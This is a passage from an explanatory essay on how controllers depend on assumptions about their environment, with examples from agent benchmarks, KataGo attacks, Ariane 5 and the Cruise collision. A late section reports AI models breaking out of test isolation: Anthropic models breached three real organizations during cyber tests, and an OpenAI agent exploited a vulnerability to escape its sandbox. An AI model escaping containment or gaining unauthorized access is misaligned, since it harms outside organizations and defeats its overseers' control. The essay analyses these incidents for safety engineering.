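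GPT-4o, one of the strongest models at the time, completed about 61% of the shop tasks in a single attempt, but it would complete fewer than 25% of them eight times out of eight. If every task had had the same 61% chance of success, it would have completed only about 2% of them eight times in a row. The model was therefore dependable on some tasks and erratic on others. Some of this variation may come from the model rather than the customer, since a language model's answers can vary slightly even when its input doesn't.

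*τ²-bench*, a successor by Barres and colleagues (2025), changes who can use the tools. In its telephone-support tasks, the simulated customer has to carry out some steps, such as changing a setting on the phone, while the agent gives instructions. The same models did significantly worse here than when they could perform every step themselves. Their knowledge of telephones was the same in both arrangements, but guiding another person through a step is a different task from performing it.

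Newer models have replaced the ones in these tests, so the scores are out of date. The tests also use simulated customers, who may be more patient or more predictable than real ones. A company that wants to know how its agent will do with its own customers would need evidence about those customers as well as the model's score.

### From changes tried to changes not tried

A single failure can disprove a general claim about a controller. For example, KataGo's loss to a bad player disproved the claim that it beats every bad player, regardless of how many games it won later. Successes are harder to interpret because their meaning depends on how the experimenter chose the environments.

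If the experimenter draws the surroundings independently at random from a fixed collection and sees no failure in 59 draws, one can be 95% confident that the controller fails in fewer than 5% of such draws. This is useful for disturbances such as sticky actions, which occur at a known rate regardless of what the controller does. But the figure applies only to that collection, and choosing the collection already requires an assumption about the environment. In CoinRun, success on thousands of levels with the coin on the right would not show whether the controller succeeds when the coin is on the left.

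The original ring attack won none of 50 games against the repaired KataGo, which gave 95% confidence that its true win rate was below 6%. That bound was sound for that opponent, but it doesn't extend to an opponent that adapts, because adaptation isn't random sampling. After more training, the opponent was a different environment for KataGo, and it won nearly half its games.

Searching for a harmful environment is better than waiting for one to turn up, but an unsuccessful search can make a controller look more robust than it is. In the nine rounds of attack and defence, three of the opponents did poorly against the versions of KataGo they had trained to beat, which made those versions look more robust than the rest. The final opponent, which trained for longer, then beat every version, including those three, even when they searched deeply. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the earlier opponents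 had got stuck in training.

To rule out effects from changes that nobody has tried, we need an argument that covers all of those changes at once. The thermostat's invariant covers every pattern of heating and cooling within the limits its proof assumes. An equivalent proof for KataGo would have to cover every legal sequence of moves by the opponent. The rules of Go define these sequences exactly, but there are far too many for anyone to check.

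## Surveys and incident records: which assumptions are stated and which fail

A proof covers untried changes only if its assumptions about the environment are true. Research papers show which assumptions engineers write down, and accident reports show some that turned out to be false.

### What 104 papers assume

Li and colleagues drew their 14 kinds of assumption from 104 papers, published between 2014 and 2024, on cyber-physical systems (computer-controlled physical systems such as cars and drones). Of these papers, 43 concern verification, 36 control, and 25 monitoring and recovery while a system runs. The papers contain 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees in total.

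Each assumption helps link a guarantee about a model to a deployed system. For example, engineers may prove an error rate for a monitor trained on recorded driving. That rate applies to a car on the road only if the car's readings follow the same distribution as the recordings. If they don't, the proof is still correct for the model but isn't evidence about the car.

Li and colleagues coded the papers by hand in three steps:

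1. They marked every guarantee, the assumptions that support it, and anything the paper says about what happens if an assumption fails. They looked for phrases such as "provided that" as well as the word "assume". They left out statements that no observation could refute, such as "the environment behaves reasonably".
2. They labelled each assumption with one or more of 14 tags for its subject. They drafted the tags on a pilot batch and revised them until new cases fitted without further changes.
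3. They grouped the tags into four categories, and coded 10–20% of the material twice to check for consistency.

An assumption can have more than one tag. For example, an assumption about the speed of a camera's object detector is tagged for both timing and perception. The 423 assumptions have 637 tags in total, and the percentages below are shares of those tags.

| Category | Share of tags | Largest tags in it |
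|---|---|---|
| modelling | 53.8% | properties of the chosen mathematical description, 35.5%; how well the model fits the system, 14.3% |
| external constraints | 19.0% | simulators, maps and other fixed tools, 10.0%; environment and other agents, 7.1% |
| physical | 18.7% | starting or operating states, 6.0% |
| sensing and perception | 8.5% | each below 6% |

Li and colleagues report only that the human behaviour tag is below 6%, but their other figures show that it is much rarer. Subtracting the two largest external-constraint tags from the total for that category leaves 1.9% for human behaviour and equipment faults combined, or about 12 tags in the whole collection.

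A tag's share depends on what is counted. The environment tag occurs about 45 times, so if each occurrence belongs to a different assumption, about 11% of the assumptions have it. Li and colleagues also warn that the broad tag for mathematical descriptions may include statements that belong under sensing or perception. For instance, a paper that includes a camera's delay in its equations has made an assumption about timing without listing it separately.

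Some of the survey's figures are lower because Li and colleagues excluded research on security and on how people interact with cyber-physical systems, where assumptions about attackers and users would be most common. The low share for human behaviour therefore doesn't show that engineers in general ignore people. The papers may also omit assumptions for lack of space, and the engineers who build a system may check conditions that no paper mentions.

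The shares are based on the number of statements and don't reflect their importance. A paper about the battery robot might state ten assumptions about the form of the equations and one that d is zero. The assumption about d would be less than a tenth of the total, but it alone would determine whether the robot survives in the long run.

### Starting states and missing readings

Safety is the most common type of guarantee in the survey, making up 27% of the guarantee tags. Li and colleagues find that many claims of safety or robustness hold only if the system starts within a stated set of states. They give no count, but the tag for starting or operating states occurs only about 38 times, so "many" should not be read as "most".

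The thermostat's invariant covers only houses that start between 18.5 and 21.5 degrees, so it doesn't apply to a house that has cooled to 12 degrees while its owners were away. Covering that house takes a separate argument, like the earlier one about a room that an open window had cooled to 17 degrees.

Two methods described as robust may also cover different starting states, which makes them hard to compare. Li and colleagues ask researchers to report the shape and size of the set of starting states and to test how much the result depends on it.

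They make a similar request about sensing, because many papers seem to take accurate readings for granted. They mention Yang and Ozay's work as an example of good practice. It limits how many measurements may go missing in any window of a given length. Suppose that at most one of any five consecutive thermostat readings goes missing, and that the thermostat keeps its last setting until the next reading arrives. Readings are then at most two minutes apart, so the room can drift by up to one degree between them instead of half a degree, and the invariant widens to between 18 and 22 degrees. With no limit on missing readings, the burner could stay off indefinitely.

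### Operational design domains

Makers of automated vehicles state part of their environment class in an operational design domain. SAE J3016, the standard that defines the industry's terms, uses this name for the conditions in which a driving system is meant to function. For an imaginary robotaxi, the domain and the checks on it might look like this:

| Condition | Limit | How the vehicle can detect an exit |
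|---|---|---|
| area and road type | mapped city streets, no motorways | it compares its position with a map |
| speed | streets with a limit of up to 30 mph | it reads the limit from the map or from signs |
| time | 8 p.m. to 6 a.m. | it checks a clock |
| weather | no heavy rain or fog | rain sensors, a shorter camera range, weather reports |
| traffic | no police officer directing vehicles | object recognition, or a message from a control centre |

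If the vehicle is about to leave the domain, it can ask a human driver to take over. A vehicle without a driver must bring itself to what the standard calls a minimal risk condition, for example by pulling over. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that this is a stable stopped state meant to reduce the risk of a crash, and that despite the name, the risk is not necessarily as low as possible.

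Stating these conditions lets other people check them and lets the vehicle monitor some of them while it drives. Conditions that can be checked reliably with a clock or a map are much easier to monitor than those that depend on recognizing a police officer's gestures, which is a separate perception problem. The vehicle also can't monitor a condition that nobody has listed.

An operational design domain specifies where and when the vehicle may drive, but not how likely a pedestrian is to step into the road or how other drivers will respond, so it isn't an environment model either. In the battery robot example, it would correspond to narrowing the set of docks without giving r or d for any of them.

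### Ariane 5 flight 501

The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up on 4 June 1996, about 40 seconds into its flight sequence. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Ariane 5 Inquiry Board, 1996), the official report, attributes the loss to guidance software reused almost unchanged from Ariane 4.

The rocket had two identical guidance units, one active and one in reserve. Each unit measured the rocket's motion and calculated its orientation, and a main computer used the results to steer the engine nozzles. The failure developed as follows:

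1. A routine for aligning the units before launch kept running after lift-off. It served no purpose in flight. In earlier Ariane rockets it allowed a quick restart if the countdown stopped at the last moment, and launch crews had used this feature once, in 1989.
2. The routine converted a number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, and the number became too large.
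3. The conversion error shut down the reserve unit. The active unit shut down for the same reason about 0.05 seconds later.
4. The active unit sent diagnostic data, and the main computer processed them as flight data.
5. The main computer swung the nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from its direction of flight, and the air tore it apart.

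Engineers had checked every operation that might fail and found seven variables that could cause a conversion error. They protected four and left three unprotected, including the one that later failed, partly to limit the processor's workload. They reasoned that these three were physically limited or had a large safety margin.

The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to test this reasoning. The project's partners had also agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the guidance unit's specification, so they had never analysed whether the new trajectory was harmless. If the variable grew in proportion to horizontal velocity, even a fourfold margin on Ariane 4 would have been too small for Ariane 5.

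Three parts of the design count as controller errors: the unprotected conversion, the rule that any software error shuts down the unit, and the main computer's failure to recognize diagnostic data. The shutdown rule makes sense for a random hardware fault in one unit, because the other can take over, but it fails when both units run identical software on nearly identical input, because they then stop together. The false assumption about the environment was that horizontal velocity would stay within the range the software could handle.

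Whether sensing also failed depends on which part counts as the controller. If it is the guidance unit, its instruments were working and its readings showed how the rocket was moving. If it is the main computer, the guidance units are part of its environment, and the computer received a false observation.

A complete extraction would have included an entry such as "shut down if the number exceeds 32,767". That entry would disprove the trace property that the unit keeps working whatever it measures. But the engineers already had the code, and their own check had shown that the conversion could fail. In effect, they had checked the software against every environment, then dismissed three of the seven warnings because of an untested belief about the actual environment. The same entry was harmless on Ariane 4, whose trajectory could not push the number past the limit.

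After the accident, investigators ran the guidance software with the recorded Ariane 5 trajectory, and the simulation reproduced the failure. Engineers could have run a similar test before the launch by feeding a guidance unit simulated accelerations from the predicted trajectory. They didn't, because the specification omitted that trajectory. They ran many simulations of the complete flight, but with a software stand-in for the guidance units, so these simulations never ran the code that failed.

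The Inquiry Board recommended identifying every implicit assumption the code makes about the values it receives. It also wanted each critical device to come with a declaration of its operating limits, much like an operational design domain. Such a declaration would have revealed the conflict with the new trajectory. In its statement on the findings, *Ariane 501* (1996), the European Space Agency promised tests of the guidance electronics on real trajectories.

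### The Cruise collision in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023 a human-driven Nissan in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car braked but hit her and stopped with her underneath. It then pulled forward to get out of traffic, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), which the company submitted to the US road safety regulator, says that after a collision, a subsystem either kept the car where it was or made it pull over, depending on who else was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. The subsystem wrongly classified this collision as a side impact and ordered the car to pull over. A later Cruise statement, which summarizes an analysis by the engineering firm Exponent, adds that an error in the car's map contributed to the movement, because the map did not show that the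 car was already in the outermost lane.

Koopman reconstructs the timing from Exponent's report. The car stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact and started moving again about a twentieth of a second later. Staff at a remote assistance centre connected to it after the manoeuvre had begun. The car reached 7.7 mph before the trapped pedestrian's resistance made a wheel spin. It detected the abnormal motion and slowed to a stop 8.8 seconds after the impact, without recognizing that a person was underneath. Had it not detected the motion, it might have continued for up to 100 feet.

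The main sensing failure was that the software did not classify or track the pedestrian's legs, although it briefly detected them and a side camera showed the feet and lower legs throughout. The car's body also blocked part of the close-range view of its lidar, a laser sensor that measures distances. Exponent identified no hardware or software fault, so Koopman calls these functional insufficiencies, meaning that the parts worked as designed but the design could not handle the situation.

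Pulling over after a side impact is reasonable if nobody is under the car and the car can reach a safer place. In this collision, a person was underneath and there was no further lane to move into, so both assumptions were false. The manoeuvre was meant to reach a minimal risk condition, so even a rule for dealing with trouble can depend on assumptions about the environment.

The controller also had a design weakness that didn't depend on how it classified the impact. Koopman argues that after apparently hitting a pedestrian and losing track of her, the car should not have moved without approval from the remote staff. With that rule, the car would have stayed stationary despite the same false classification. Cruise updated the collision subsystem and reports that a car with the new software would have stayed where it was.

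Cruise's statement describes the initial impact as unavoidable, but Koopman cites Exponent's finding that the car could have avoided all contact by braking as soon as the pedestrian entered its lane, 0.78 seconds before the impact. Before that, the car had predicted paths for the Nissan and the pedestrian that were consistent with a collision, but its software did not account for the possibility that the two might collide. Cruise staff called it unrealistic to expect the car to track a pedestrian through such an event. But other people's accidents are part of ordinary traffic, and Koopman expects a robotaxi to respond reasonably to most of them.

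How much a complete extraction would have revealed depends on what counts as an observation. A table for the collision subsystem alone would have contained the entry "side impact: pull over", which looks harmless. It would not have shown that a person under the car could produce that reading. A table that started from raw camera images would have included the case of a person trapped under the car, but among an astronomical number of others. To find it, an engineer would need to know which images a car records when someone is trapped underneath, and that knowledge is part of an environment model.

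Either table would still have been useful. "After any collision, the car stays still until a person approves the movement" is a condition on observations and actions, so an engineer could have used the table to find that it was false, although the reading "collision" would still have to be correct. This would not have predicted the accident, but it might have led someone to ask when moving is dangerous.

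An operational design domain would not have helped much. The collision happened on a city street with some lighting and a 25 mph speed limit, and Koopman notes that investigators named no environmental factor as a contributing cause. The conditions listed above for the imaginary robotaxi would not have triggered an exit either, because all of them would have been satisfied until the Nissan hit the pedestrian, and none covers such an event.

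### Tests that were not isolated

In July 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, disclosed that some of its cybersecurity tests had affected real organizations. Its account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), describes three incidents in which a model reached the internet from within a test environment run by another company, or while interacting with it, and then gained unauthorized access to a real organization's systems.

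The test environment was assumed to have no internet connection, so that a model could attack only practice targets. *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests* (bne IntelliNews, 2026) reports that a configuration error had given the models internet access. Fortune (2026) instead describes the models as having broken out of the environment, which suggests that they defeated a working barrier. If the configuration error is the right explanation, the isolation assumption was false before the models did anything.

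OpenAI had disclosed a different kind of failure earlier that month. bne IntelliNews reports that one of OpenAI's agents used an unknown vulnerability to leave an isolated test environment and reach the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The barrier was in place, but the agent got through it. Checking the configuration before a test could have caught Anthropic's problem, but catching OpenAI's would also have required an assumption about how the barrier responds to everything the agent might do.

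Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* reports that in Anthropic's tests, all three models reached real systems but acted on the mistaken assumption that they were still in a simulation. This resembles the example of the two buildings with different wiring, where the robot does the same thing in both but causes damage in only one. The two cases match exactly only if nothing the models observed distinguished a real target from a practice one.

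If some observations did distinguish them, continuing was also a controller error. A model that stops as soon as it has evidence of a real target is safer than one that relies on the description of the exercise. The people running the test are still responsible for the isolation, since a model may receive no such evidence or receive it too late.

A complete table for one of these models, if it could be produced, would show that the model tries to break into systems during such exercises, which is the ability the tests were meant to measure. It could also show whether the model stops when an observation identifies its target as real. But no entry would show whether the test environment has an internet connection, so the testers had to inspect the environment to find out.

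### How often assumptions hold

In all three incidents, a false assumption about the environment contributed to the harm. We can't tell from these incidents how often such assumptions are false, because investigators write reports about failures and rarely about normal operation. Suppose one company reuses software in 20 new settings and another in 20,000, and each has ten accidents. Their reports might look the same, although the first company's failure rate is 50% and the second's is 0.05%.

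The choice of cases also affects which assumptions seem weak. Sensing played a part in the Cruise collision, and sensing and perception make up only 8.5% of the tags in the survey by Li and colleagues. However, three prominent incidents are not a random sample, and the survey covers research papers, not the design documents for these systems, so this comparison does not show that the assumptions engineers mention least are the ones that fail most.

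Investigators also know which assumption failed, whereas the designers had to judge many at once. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board writes that reviews in a programme of this size successfully deal with thousands of problems and potential failures. We cannot tell from the report on one unprotected variable how many others, in this or other rockets, never caused trouble.

Reports also do not always identify a single cause. Any one of several changes might have saved Ariane 5, including protecting the conversion, switching off the alignment routine at lift-off and keeping the units running after an error. A report's emphasis depends partly on its purpose. Cruise (2024) published a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which examined the company's dealings with regulators and explicitly excluded the safety of its cars. Koopman used the same report and Exponent's analysis to draw lessons about safety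 engineering.

Anthropic did disclose that it found the three incidents by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026). That is about one incident per 47,000 runs, but it isn't the rate at which isolation failed, because a model may have had internet access in many other runs without using it. To estimate how dangerous an isolation failure is, one would need to know how many runs had internet access and what share of those led to an incident.

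Using past driving data and simulations, the Cruise recall report also estimates that the problem could cause a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Almost no single car would ever have such a collision, but if all 950 copies of the software were in cars that drove 100 miles a day, the fleet would have one every three and a half months at the higher rate and about every three years at the lower one.

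Cruise made the estimate itself, partly from simulations that require assumptions about traffic and pedestrians. To show on the road, with 95% confidence, that such collisions happen less than once every 10 million miles, the fleet would have to drive about 30 million miles without one, which would take almost a year at 95,000 miles a day. The result would apply only to the software and traffic conditions of that year.
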